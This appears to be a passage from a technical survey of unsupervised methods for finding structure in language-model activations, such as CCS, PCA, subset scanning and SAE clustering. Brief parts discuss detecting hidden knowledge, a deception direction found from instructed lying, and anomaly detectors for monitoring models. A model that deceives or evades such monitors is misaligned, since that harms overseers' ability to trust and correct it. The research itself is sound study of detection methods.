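Burns and colleagues wanted a loss that ignores scale because later layers can compensate for changes in scale, as in the earlier example of an easy and a hard feature. If the activations along one direction are made ten times smaller and the next layer's weights for that direction ten times larger, the output stays the same, but the variance along that direction falls by a factor of 100.

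This is harder to do exactly in transformers, because most of their layers first divide each activation by a measure of its overall size. Shrinking one large direction would therefore enlarge all the others, and later weights generally can't undo that for every input at once.

Even where the rescaling is possible, training may still push the weights toward a particular scale. Suppose an input with variance 1 is multiplied by a weight $a$ to give an activation, which the next layer multiplies by $b$, so that its contribution to the output has size $s = ab$. Many training procedures use weight decay, which adds a multiple of $a^2+b^2$ to the loss. For a given $s$, this penalty is smallest when $a$ and $b$ both equal $\sqrt{s}$. The variance of the activation is then $a^2 = s$, so a direction that contributes twice as much has twice the variance. If every direction worked like this, PCA would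 rank them by how much they contribute.

Real networks don't follow this rule closely, as Lampinen and colleagues showed in experiments with easy and hard features. The rescaling argument shows that variance need not reflect use, but the weight-decay argument gives a reason to expect some relationship between them, so variance is probably a weak clue to use. The accuracies in the table don't show how weak, because Burns and colleagues did not change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

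### Finding the wrong pair of clusters

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a classifier can output $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$ when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the classifier is perfectly consistent and confident, and its loss is zero, even if the property has nothing to do with truth.

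A second theorem uses a version of the loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. It shows that for any classifier and any way of dividing the questions into two groups, another classifier produces that division with the same loss.

These theorems show that such classifiers exist, but a weighted sum of activations may not be able to express them, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and they tested what the methods find in practice using film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each text ended with a statement that the review was positive or negative. They then added "Banana" to half of the pairs and "Shed" to the other half.

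With the added words, the accuracy of CCS, PCA and k-means on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means separated the pairs by the added word instead. The results of CCS varied with the random start, and from a substantial number of the 50 starts it identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

This may seem odd, because both texts in a pair end with the same word and the methods use the difference between them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how the word can survive the subtraction. The effect of "positive" versus "negative" on the last activation may depend on the word that follows. If that effect is $c_B$ before "Banana" and $c_S$ before "Shed", subtracting the overall averages leaves

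$$\pm\tfrac{1}{2}(c_B-c_S) + t_i\tau + \text{noise}.$$

There are now two ways to divide the pairs: by the added word or by the right answer. If the two effects are perpendicular and the noise is equal in all directions, PC1 follows the added word whenever $\tfrac{1}{2}|c_B-c_S|$ is greater than $|\tau|$. Whether this happens depends on the dataset. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test on topic classification, PC1 still followed the right answer and PC2 followed the added word, so PCA still did well.

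Farquhar and colleagues also tested a more realistic distraction, someone's opinion. The text described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and then stated her view of the review. The researchers chose her view at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's view accurately but the review's sentiment poorly. Stating her view once was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5. It took several repetitions in a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, so this kind of training may make a model less susceptible to such distractions.

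Farquhar and colleagues point out that the methods may have found something simpler than the model's representation of Alice's beliefs, namely whether a text repeats her word. If Alice says "positive", only the text that ends in "positive" repeats it. A direction that represents this repetition would separate the pairs in exactly the same way as one that represents Alice's beliefs.

In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, then asked for her answer about a new text without stating her opinion of it. On texts about companies, CCS learned to predict Alice's answer from almost half of its starting points. PCA and k-means mostly predicted the topic correctly, but plots of the first three principal components showed four clusters, which an analyst could have divided by topic or by whether the text was about a company.

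Burns suggested that a model would contain few directions resembling truth, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs satisfies the same consistency rules. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, also thought that readers had been too enthusiastic about the original results. Farquhar and colleagues report that he built several different classifiers that all had low loss and high accuracy.

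### Removing the distraction first

Laurito and colleagues proposed cluster normalisation as a partial solution. They average the two activations in each pair, which cancels most of what distinguishes "Yes" from "No" and true from false. They then group the pairs by these averages and normalise each group separately. If one group contains the "Banana" pairs and the other the "Shed" pairs, this removes both $c_B$ and $c_S$ and leaves only $t_i\tau$ and noise.

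They tested it on film reviews with Mistral-7B. The figures are accuracies on the reviews' sentiment.

| Method | Random word added | Alice's opinion added |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PC1 of differences | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| PC1 with cluster normalisation | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Supervised classifier | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The supervised score of 0.94 shows that information about sentiment was still present when PC1 and CCS performed at about chance. Cluster normalisation recovered much of that information in three of the four comparisons. With Alice's opinion, normalisation hardly helped PC1, which the opinion had affected less.

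Laurito and colleagues generally found weaker distraction than Farquhar and colleagues. They could not reproduce the result about companies in any of three models. CCS was accurate in all three, with or without their method. The choice of model evidently matters, and neither set of experiments supports a general estimate of how often these methods find the wrong division.

Cluster normalisation can also remove the truth signal. If every right answer in a group is yes, the group's average difference includes all of $\tau$, so subtracting that average removes $\tau$ from the group. This is most likely in small groups, and the clustering algorithm could form groups of only five pairs. With balanced answers, about one in 16 random groups of five would have the same answer throughout. A topic on which nearly all the answers are yes would cause the same problem in a larger group.

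Cluster normalisation also doesn't make the results less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. On statements designed to exploit common misconceptions, PC1 scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.79 with one that asked the model to take each claim literally and avoid common myths. Both scores were the same with or without normalisation. Farquhar and colleagues had found a similar effect and argued that a method that detected knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions. An analyst without labels has no principled way to choose the better prompt.

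### Consistency relative to spread

Later work suggests that CCS works for a different reason than the one that motivated it. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained classifiers on Llama-2-7B using only the confidence term or only the consistency term of the CCS loss. On five datasets where CCS did well, the confidence term still gave 81–100% accuracy, while the consistency term gave 60–70%.

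The consistency term fails because a direction with hardly any variance satisfies it. If every projection is close to zero, every probability is close to 0.5, and each pair of probabilities adds up to about one. The confidence term pushes the search away from such directions and towards large variance. On film reviews, directions trained on confidence alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with PC1. So CCS relies partly on the same preference for large variance as PCA.

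Schouten and Bloem argue that the search should measure consistency relative to spread. Let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the projections of the two normalised activations in a pair. The sum $u_i+v_i$ should be small compared with the size of the projections themselves, which gives the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_i (u_i+v_i)^2}{\sum_i (u_i^2+v_i^2)}.$$

Since $(u_i+v_i)^2 + (u_i-v_i)^2 = 2(u_i^2+v_i^2)$, minimizing this ratio is the same as maximizing the differences relative to the total. This is equivalent to whitening all the activations and then taking PC1 of the pair differences. It also compares two scatter matrices, as invariant coordinate selection does, but one of them comes from the pairs. The ratio, like the bimodal search, does not depend on the scale of a direction, but minimizing it is an eigenvalue problem, so it doesn't need the random starting point that the bimodal search does.

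The benefit over ordinary PCA depends on which token's activations one uses. PC1 of the differences did about as well as the other methods at the answer word. The accuracies at the full stop after that word were as follows.

| Dataset | PC1 of differences | CCS, median of 30 starts | Two eigenvalue methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56% | 92% | 93% and 94% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 99% | 99% and 99% |
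| Cities | 51% | 98% | 99% and 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 93% | 93% and 93% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 88% | 89% and 88% |

On three of the five datasets, the top principal component was nearly useless for separating true from false, although another direction did so with at least 92% accuracy. This is strong evidence that PCA can miss relevant structure even in carefully paired data. Massive activations might be part of the reason, since some models produce them at punctuation marks.

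The eigenvalues also help diagnose failures. CCS gave unstable results on some harder datasets. On one set of logical entailment questions, its accuracy at the answer word averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points across random starts. Schouten and Bloem conclude that the pairs in such datasets differ in more than one way, so no single direction stands out. In one of their tests, truth and polarity (whether a sentence affirms or denies something) shared a subspace. Seeing several directions is more informative than seeing only the one a random start reaches, but someone still has to decide which one represents truth.

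Fry and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, had earlier replaced the CCS loss with another that gave higher accuracy in tentative results. A better loss can bring a search closer to the strongest difference between the pairs, but that difference may still not be the one the analyst wanted.

### Structure that comes from the text

In 2025, some interpretability researchers objected more broadly that activations reflect the input texts as well as the model's computation, so clusters may exist in the activations simply because they exist in the texts. The "Banana" and "Shed" experiment shows how easily this could happen. Even an untrained transformer computes different activations for two different words, and its nonlinear layers mix each word with what came before, so its activations would probably also divide the pairs by the added word.

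A related problem is that activations can contain variation that later layers ignore, as in the two-unit circuit described earlier, which checks whether two inputs are equal.

One reply to the objection is to study gradients as well as activations. The gradient measures how much a small change in each coordinate would alter a later result. In the two-unit circuit, the next layer adds the two outputs, so the gradient is (1, 1) for every input. If a nonlinear function followed the sum, the gradient would still be a multiple of (1, 1). Gradients therefore provide the information about later weights that PCA and projection pursuit lack. However, they describe only small changes, and attempts to learn dictionaries from them have been sensitive to training settings.

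Another reply is to check how much the words alone can predict. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) did this with Gemma 3 4B, using 85 prompts that described either impossible things, such as square circles, or similar situations that make sense. A linear classifier trained on labelled activations separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where chance is 0.5. Classifiers based on words or letter sequences reached at most 0.52, so the activations seem to contain information that simple word counts do not.

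Lee's principal component plots showed no clean clusters for the types of statement, so the information that the classifier used was hard to see without labels. At layer 12, PC1 held 92% of the variance and was almost perfectly correlated with the length of the activation vector. Dividing each activation by its length reduced PC1's share to 26%. The study is small, and Lee wrote every coherent statement as a control, so the classifier might have picked up some other difference between the controls and the rest.

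The most direct reply would be to move activations along a truth direction and see whether the model's answers change, but neither Lee nor Burns and colleagues did so. A weaker test of behaviour-relevance is whether the direction predicts the model's answers. This test is also of limited use for finding hidden knowledge, because a direction that always predicted the answers would reveal nothing beyond what the model already writes. The interesting cases are those where the direction and the answers disagree.

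Burns and colleagues produced some disagreement by placing absurd questions and answers before each prompt, including a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8% for CCS and from 80.0% to 83.4% for the bimodal search. PC1's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 76.7%.

The activations seem to retain the knowledge while the output gets worse. The output may get worse more because the unusual prompt confuses the model than because the model imitates falsehoods, since most of the other models hardly reacted to the absurd text and correct answers in the same position had similar effects. Burns and colleagues did not test models that actively lie, because they knew of no suitable setup. Bajwa and Poesio later found a deception direction, but they used labelled examples of instructed lying, so their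 result does not show that a search without labels would have found it.

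## Scanning for unusual groups of inputs and neurons together

Most of the methods so far look for a direction and then see which inputs stand out along it. Subset scanning searches for a group of inputs and a group of neurons at the same time, so that the chosen inputs all have unusual activations at the chosen neurons. A neuron here means one coordinate of the activation. For example, the search is designed to find 30 prompts that are unusual at the same 50 neurons and ordinary at all the others.

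Early uses were outside language models. Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, scanned one recording at a time for small alterations that make a speech recogniser output a sentence the attacker chose. Altered recordings scored as more unusual than clean ones with an AUROC of 0.98 in one layer, but the AUROC was 0.04 in another layer of the same network. A value that low means altered recordings almost always scored as less unusual than clean ones, so the scan was probably testing the wrong end of the activations' range.

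In *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content*, Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2021) scanned groups of images because images from one generator might share a trace too faint to see in any single image. They report better detection than earlier methods on several generators.

### From activations to p-values

The analyst first records activations on $B$ reference inputs that are known to be normal. Each test activation then becomes an empirical p-value, which depends only on its rank among the reference activations at the same neuron:

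$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference activations at least as large}}{1 + B}.$$

With 999 reference inputs, an activation gets a p-value of 0.02 if 19 of those inputs produce one at least as high. If the test inputs resemble the reference inputs, each neuron's p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of its activation distribution, and about 5% fall below 0.05. Reversing the comparison detects unusually low activations instead of high ones.

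### Scoring a group

A single small p-value means little, so the scan scores a whole group by its excess of small ones. Suppose a group contains $N$ p-values and a share $s$ of them fall below a threshold $\alpha$. The Berk–Jones score is

$$N\left[s\ln\frac{s}{\alpha} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

The bracketed term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed share and the expected share. It is zero when the two shares are equal, and the scan counts it only when the observed share is larger.

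For example, 20 inputs and 100 neurons give 2,000 p-values. Suppose 130 of them are below 0.05, where chance would give 100. Suppose also that 10 of the inputs and 20 of the neurons form a group of 200 p-values, of which 40 are below 0.05. The group scores

$$200\left[0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.05} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.95}\right] \approx 28,$$

while the full 2,000 score about 4. Both have 30 more small p-values than chance would give, but in the full table they are mixed with 1,800 ordinary results.

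A common alternative, Higher Criticism, divides the excess by its standard deviation under chance. It gives 9.7 for the group and 3.1 for the full table, and it tends to be highest for small groups with extreme p-values. With either score, the scan usually tries several values of $\alpha$ and keeps the highest score.

A score of 28 is unremarkable for the best group in the table, because the scan picks the group after seeing the data. If the analyst had picked the group of 200 in advance, the probability of scoring 28 by chance would be less than one in a trillion. But in a table of pure noise, the scan could choose a single input and only the neurons where that input's p-value is below 0.05. Each of those neurons adds $\ln 20$, or about 3, to the score. Nearly three-quarters of noise tables this size contain an input with at least nine such neurons, enough for a score of 27, and 44% contain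 one with at least ten, enough for 30.

*Inhomogeneous Submatrix Detection* (2026) proves, for a related scan, that a threshold somewhat above the logarithm of the number of candidate groups prevents nearly all false alarms. There are about $e^{60}$ ways to choose 10 of the 20 inputs and 20 of the 100 neurons, so the threshold would be above 60. This threshold is cautious, but correlated neurons could still cause false alarms. If 20 neurons were copies of one another, one unusual value would produce 20 small p-values. It is safer to run the same scan on batches of normal inputs and compare the scores, as Cintas and colleagues did with batches of real images.

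### Choosing inputs and neurons in turn

A set of $M$ test inputs can form $2^M$ groups. For 800 inputs, that number has 241 digits, before considering which neurons to include. The linear-time subset scanning property reduces the number of groups to check at each step to $M$.

When the neurons and $\alpha$ are fixed, every input contributes the same number of p-values, so all groups of 50 inputs have the same $N$. The best of these groups contains the 50 inputs with the most small p-values. The same is true for every other group size, so the scan sorts the inputs by their number of small p-values and scores the top one, the top two and so on up to all $M$.

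It then holds the chosen inputs fixed and picks neurons in the same way. The two steps alternate until the score stops rising.

Each step finds the best inputs for the current neurons or the best neurons for the current inputs, but the final group may not be the best overall. Suppose input A has tiny p-values at neurons 1–10 and input B has them at neurons 11–30. A search that starts with neurons 1–10 chooses A, because B's p-values there are ordinary. Given A, it keeps neurons 1–10 and stops with a score of 30. Input B with neurons 11–30 would score 60, but reaching that group requires changing the input and the neurons together. Searches therefore start from many random groups, but may still end at a local maximum.

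### False statements, toxic text and stereotypes

Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) applied the method to two language models, BERT base and OPT 6.7B, in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*. They used "hallucinations" to mean factual errors, such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya". The models read these sentences but did not write them, so the experiment tests whether activations distinguish true from false text, not whether they reveal that a model is about to make something up.

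Rateike and colleagues used a reference set of 1,500 true statements about cities. Each test set had 800 statements, 10% of them false. Activations can shift up or down, so they tried two ways of detecting both. One scans for high and low extremes separately and combines the flagged statements. The other scans for both at once, removes the statements it flags, and repeats this twice. They used the Higher Criticism statistic and ran everything on a laptop.

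For comparison, they trained a small neural network on 1,739 false and 1,688 true statements about other topics. The table gives precision (the share of flagged sentences that were false) and then recall (the share of false sentences flagged), averaged over ten test sets. Flagging sentences at random would give a precision of about 0.1.

| Model and layer | Trained classifier | Separate high and low scans | Three repeated scans |
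|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 10 | 0.099 / 0.730 | 0.091 / 0.610 | 0.114 / 0.631 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.128 / 0.428 | 0.065 / 0.465 | 0.085 / 0.392 |
| OPT, layer 20 | 0.330 / 0.742 | 0.450 / 0.605 | 0.160 / 0.734 |
| OPT, layer 24 | 0.274 / 0.752 | 0.693 / 0.418 | 0.149 / 0.685 |

None of the methods worked well on BERT. On OPT, the separate scans had higher precision than the classifier but lower recall, without being given any false statements beforehand. The repeated scans did little better than chance overall, although the first of the three did well. At layer 24, the first scan had a precision of 0.81 and found 27% of the false statements, but the later scans added mostly true statements.

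The 0.693 precision may not be reliable. Elsewhere, Rateike and colleagues report a precision of only 0.191 for the separate scans at the same 10% share. They don't state the layer for those results, but several accompanying figures match those they report for OPT's layer 24. Precision also varied widely between the ten test sets. With only 80 false statements, the real pattern may barely outscore the highest-scoring group of true statements, so only some runs find it.

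The same results also cover a test set with more anomalies. Each cell again gives precision and recall for the separate scans.

| Anomalous text | 10% of test set | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 0.191 / 0.462 | 0.931 / 0.288 | 1.000 / 0.256 |
| Toxic web text | 0.153 / 0.480 | 0.317 / 0.416 | 0.740 / 0.196 |
| Stereotypes | 0.092 / 0.345 | 0.235 / 0.464 | 0.877 / 0.943 |

Precision rises much faster than the share of anomalies because a scan, unlike a classifier, pools evidence from the whole batch. Rateike and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors could build test sets with many anomalies. But an auditor who can do that already has examples of the problem, and the method is attractive mainly because it doesn't need them.

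Some of the detected patterns may not be the intended ones. When scanning for both kinds of extreme, the first pass found 25–27% of the false statements at all three shares, and it flagged no true ones at 20% and 50%. A pattern that covers about a quarter of the false statements each time seems more likely to reflect a shared wording or subject than falsehood in general. Rateike and colleagues don't describe those statements. In the stereotype test, the "normal" sentences were unrelated to their context, so the scan may have separated relevant sentences from irrelevant ones.

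### Personas in Llama 3

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) applied the scan to newer models, using 14 personas that included personality traits, political positions and ethical theories. For each persona, they compared statements that such a person would agree with against statements that didn't fit. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the scan's precision ranged from 0.77 to almost 1 and its recall from 0.76 to almost 1.

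PCA also separated these statements, with silhouette scores between 0.77 and 0.82 on the principal components in the last layer, so this was not structure that PCA misses. The scan's contribution was to list neurons, but the lists were long. For the three traits with published counts, it selected about 1,200 of the 4,096 coordinates.

Cintas and colleagues found that a classifier limited to the selected coordinates did as well as one that used all of them. This is weak evidence that the information is located there, because a signal spread over the whole activation would be detectable in almost any 1,200 coordinates. Many of the selected coordinates were also not specific to one persona. All five ethical theories shared 719 coordinates, and each had only 15 to 57 of its own. When the scan was used to distinguish one persona from others on the same topic, precision was below 0.65 for nine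 of the 14 personas.

### What counts as normal

The method needs a clean reference set and weakens when that set contains unusual inputs. If a tenth of the reference inputs belong to the unusual group, and that group's activations exceed all the normal ones at certain neurons, its p-values there would spread between 0 and 0.1 instead of staying close to zero. A scan with $\alpha = 0.1$ could still find the group, since the same inputs would have small p-values at many neurons. Rateike and colleagues planned to test mixed reference sets but had not yet done so.

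A clean but poorly matched reference set may be a bigger problem. If the reference prompts are short and some test prompts are long, the scan may return the long ones. The detectors that EleutherAI tested on quirky models also compared new inputs with trusted ones, so they had the same weakness.

### Patterns spread over many neurons

A scan selects whole neurons, so its result depends on the axes. Akinwande and colleagues scanned the output of a function that sets negative values to zero at each neuron separately, which makes the individual neurons natural axes for that layer. The language-model studies scanned the residual stream, which has no such function. Rotating everything that the layers write to the residual stream, and adjusting the weights that read from it to match, would leave the model's output essentially unchanged. It would also change every neuron's values, so a scan could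 return a different group. Massive activations do occur in particular coordinates, but a concept need not line up with a coordinate.

Suppose the ordinary activations have variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, and 100 unusual inputs lie six standard deviations away along one direction. If that direction is a single neuron, nearly all 100 inputs have a p-value below 0.05 at that neuron. If the direction is spread evenly over all the neurons, each neuron shifts by only 0.09 standard deviations. At a neuron that shifts upwards, about six of the 100 inputs would have a p-value below 0.05 instead of the expected five, and that number varies by about two by chance. No neuron stands out, although a histogram of the activations along that direction would show the group clearly.

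With 10,000 unusual inputs, the same neuron would have about 600 small p-values instead of the 500 expected by chance, a difference much too large to be random variation. A scan can therefore detect a direction spread across many neurons if the group of inputs is large enough, but it returns a long list of neurons. The 1,200 coordinates in the persona study seem to be an example.

Scanning can also miss a pattern in the relationship between neurons. Suppose two neurons each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, so their values are almost always close. An input at +1 on one and −1 on the other has an ordinary value on each. But the difference between them is 14 standard deviations from its mean. PCA would rank that difference low, and scanning the neurons one by one would not reveal the outlier either.

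Other detectors don't depend on the axes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) includes one based on the Mahalanobis distance, which is the length of an activation after whitening with the reference covariance. Rotating the activations doesn't change this distance, but the distance adds up noise from every dimension. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, the detector would rank an unusual input above an ordinary one only 61% of the time. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) proposes a method that also needs a clean reference set but searches for unusual regions of the space with a handful of local functions, so it doesn't have to select individual neurons.

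### Scanning other coordinates

A subset scan could also use ICA components or SAE features in place of neurons. The studies described here all scanned neurons, and there seems to be no published subset scan of SAE features. Such a scan would choose the inputs and the features together, whereas two recent methods each choose one or the other. *LatentDiff* (2026) compares image datasets in SAE coordinates and picks out the images that best distinguish them. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a procedure that begins by selecting the SAE features that differ most between a model before and after harmful fine-tuning.

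SAE features would need some care because they are zero on most inputs. Rateike and colleagues' method gives each tied activation a random p-value from the range of ranks that the tied values share, which keeps the p-values evenly spread. For a feature that is active on one token in a thousand, about 5% of the zeros would then get p-values below 0.05 by chance, and a threshold of 0.05 would count them the same as real activity. Separating the two would require a much lower threshold and several thousand reference tokens.

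ICA components have almost no tied values. If a component lines up with a rare group, a histogram of that component may be enough to find the group. A scan would be more useful for a group that is only slightly unusual on each of several components.

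## Dividing the activations before looking for structure

A split among 2% of the inputs can look like just a heavy tail until someone separates those inputs from the rest. Subset scanning finds them by their unusual values, one neuron at a time. Another approach divides all the activations first, without deciding what counts as unusual, and then examines the shape of each part.

Dividing the activations first can make rare groups much easier to find. Suppose 0.1% of tokens lie on a ring around the ordinary tokens, six standard deviations from their center, in a plane where ordinary activations have variance 1 along each axis. Over all tokens, the ring raises the variance along each axis only to 1.018 and the excess kurtosis only to about 0.47. In 768 dimensions, a search through a million samples of noise could find directions with an excess kurtosis of 0.6, which is higher than the ring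 produces. Among the ring's own tokens, the variance along each axis is 19. A thousand of them would be enough for PCA to find the plane, if nothing else varied as much.

The hard part is making a division that keeps those tokens together before anyone knows the ring is there.

### Clusters of dictionary directions

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to divide the activations. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as a position on a ring. Two perpendicular directions could describe every position, but most tokens would need both. SAE training penalises each active direction, so the SAE tends to learn several directions that point to different parts of the ring and to use only a few at a time. Neighbouring directions then have a high cosine similarity, so the group can be identified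 from the SAE's dictionary of directions alone.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Link every pair of dictionary directions whose cosine similarity is above a threshold, and treat each connected set as a cluster.
2. Run the SAE on all the activations, and rebuild each one from the directions in one cluster only.
3. Discard the tokens on which none of those directions is active.
4. Run PCA on the rebuilt activations that remain, and plot pairs of components.

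A chain of neighbours connects directions on opposite sides of a ring, even though those directions are not similar to each other. Seven evenly spaced directions with nothing else in common have a cosine of only 0.62 with their neighbours, so a threshold above that would break the ring into seven separate pieces. Engels and colleagues also tried spectral clustering, which divides the same network of similarities in another way.

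They applied the method to public SAEs for GPT-2 and to SAEs they trained on three layers of Mistral 7B. In GPT-2, they found clusters in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. In Mistral, they found circles for the days and months. The circles usually appeared on the second and third principal components, because the first reflected how strongly the cluster was active.

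The third step selects tokens by their values along the directions being studied, which can create groups in pure noise. If a plane of Gaussian noise contained seven evenly spaced dictionary directions, each active only when a token's value along it exceeded two standard deviations, the plot would show most of the remaining tokens on seven lines radiating from an empty center.

The calendar order makes that explanation unlikely for the weekdays. Engels and colleagues also selected prompts about weekdays by their wording and projected Mistral's activations from those prompts onto the plane they had found. These activations formed a circle too.

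### Two indices for a plane

Engels and colleagues defined when a multi-dimensional feature is more than a combination of simpler ones, so that they wouldn't have to inspect every plot by eye. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, while separate directions for each dog breed might never be active together.

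Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so they measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts, over all rotations:

$$S = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad I(a;b) = H(a)+H(b)-H(a,b).$$

Here $H$ is entropy. Rotation leaves the joint entropy $H(a,b)$ unchanged, so the minimum is at the rotation where the entropies of the two axes have the smallest sum. ICA looks for the same axes in whitened data. The index measures the dependence that remains after the best rotation. It is zero for any Gaussian cloud and high for a ring, where one coordinate nearly determines the magnitude of the other.

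The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin band:

$$M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(|v^\top f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v^\top f+c)^2]}\right),$$

where $f$ is the feature's value and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. If two features are never active together and each is active half the time, a band along one of them contains at least half the points. A Gaussian gives about 8%.

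Both are projection indices in Jones and Sibson's sense, since each takes a projection of the data and returns a score for its shape. Engels and colleagues used them to score planes spanned by pairs of principal components (1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5) of each cluster, and averaged the results. A ring in a plane at an angle to all of these could score poorly. A cluster usually has far fewer dimensions than the full activation, so searching for the best-scoring planes within it would be a natural extension.

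Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by $(1-M_\epsilon)S$. The weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. When they combined the two indices differently, the months fell to 105th. They had already identified these clusters by eye, so the ranks show that interesting planes can score highly on the indices, but not that an analyst would have found them this way. They could interpret few of the other high-scoring clusters, and were unsure whether the method had missed features, the features had more than two dimensions, or there were not many to find.

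*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) describes a different way to automate the search, using only an autoencoder's weights. The columns of $D$ are the directions the autoencoder uses to rebuild activations, so $D^\top D$ gives the overlap between every pair. The search raises these entries to the fourth power, which leaves only the strongest overlaps, and looks for rows that contain several of similar size. According to the paper, this finds multi-dimensional structure reproducibly and without statistics from the inputs. A group's rarity therefore doesn't affect the search itself, although it can affect what the autoencoder learned in training.

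### Changing the day on the circle

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so having a circle for the weekdays is evidently not enough for weekday arithmetic.

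In Mistral and Llama, the circle for the starting day or month was visible on the first two principal components at many layers. Ordinary PCA can be enough to find the structure when every prompt is about the same subject.

For the intervention, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the top five components to a circle. They then moved an activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average, so that information about the original day elsewhere in the activation could not interfere. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually had a larger effect than replacing only the top five components.

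They repeated the test in Mistral with the plane from the SAE cluster. At layer 8, the log-odds of the original answer over the new one fell to −2.01 on average, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the prompts. A negative value means the model gave the new answer a higher probability. When they used the same layer-8 planes at layer 6, the SAE plane gave −2.32 and the fitted plane 0.029. The SAE plane therefore worked much better at layer 6, even though nobody had fitted it to the task.

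So the ring is relevant to behaviour in the stronger sense. The meaning of the positions between the days is less clear. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, and they took this as evidence that the circle represents continuous time.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found little support for that reading. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that combined each weekday with 22 different clock times. Changing the time moved the activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. PC1 mostly encoded the hour, and the weekdays formed a ring on PC2 and PC3, so 99.8% of the variation between hours was outside the ring's plane.

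They also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the ring barely changed the predicted hour, but moving it along the part of the late–early difference outside the ring's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Another experiment moved the layer-2 activation around the ring in equal steps. The output changed slowly near each weekday and quickly in between. Gupta and colleagues measured how much small changes at layer 2 affected layer 28, and found seven regions of low sensitivity that extended inwards and outwards from the days like spokes. The pattern weakened but persisted when they excluded weekday names from the output. In ordinary web text, the activations also formed seven clusters with empty space between them.

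Seven clusters are as real as a ring, but someone looking at a plot of seven points may be tempted to draw a curve through them. The mixture index would not have helped much to tell the two apart, because the formula above gives about 22% for a thin continuous ring and about 29% for seven tight clusters at the corners of a regular heptagon.

### When a rare group gets a dictionary direction

The method can find a group only if the SAE has learned directions for it. Giving a group its own direction lowers the average squared error by about $p\delta^2$, where $p$ is the group's share of the tokens and $\delta$ is its distance from the rest. A rare group also adds roughly $p\delta^2$ to the variance, so the SAE's training objective favors representing it little more than PCA's does, but an SAE has tens of thousands of directions available.

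A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can use more than one direction for a common feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models an activation as a sum of features, each with its own frequency and number of dimensions. The paper finds that SAEs can slightly reduce their loss by "tiling" a curved feature, which means covering it with many directions.

A simple calculation shows how this affects a rare group. Suppose a ring of radius $r$ appears on 5% of tokens and the SAE uses one direction at a time to describe it. With $N$ evenly spaced directions, the average squared error on those tokens is

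$$r^2\left[\frac12-\frac{N}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{N}\right].$$

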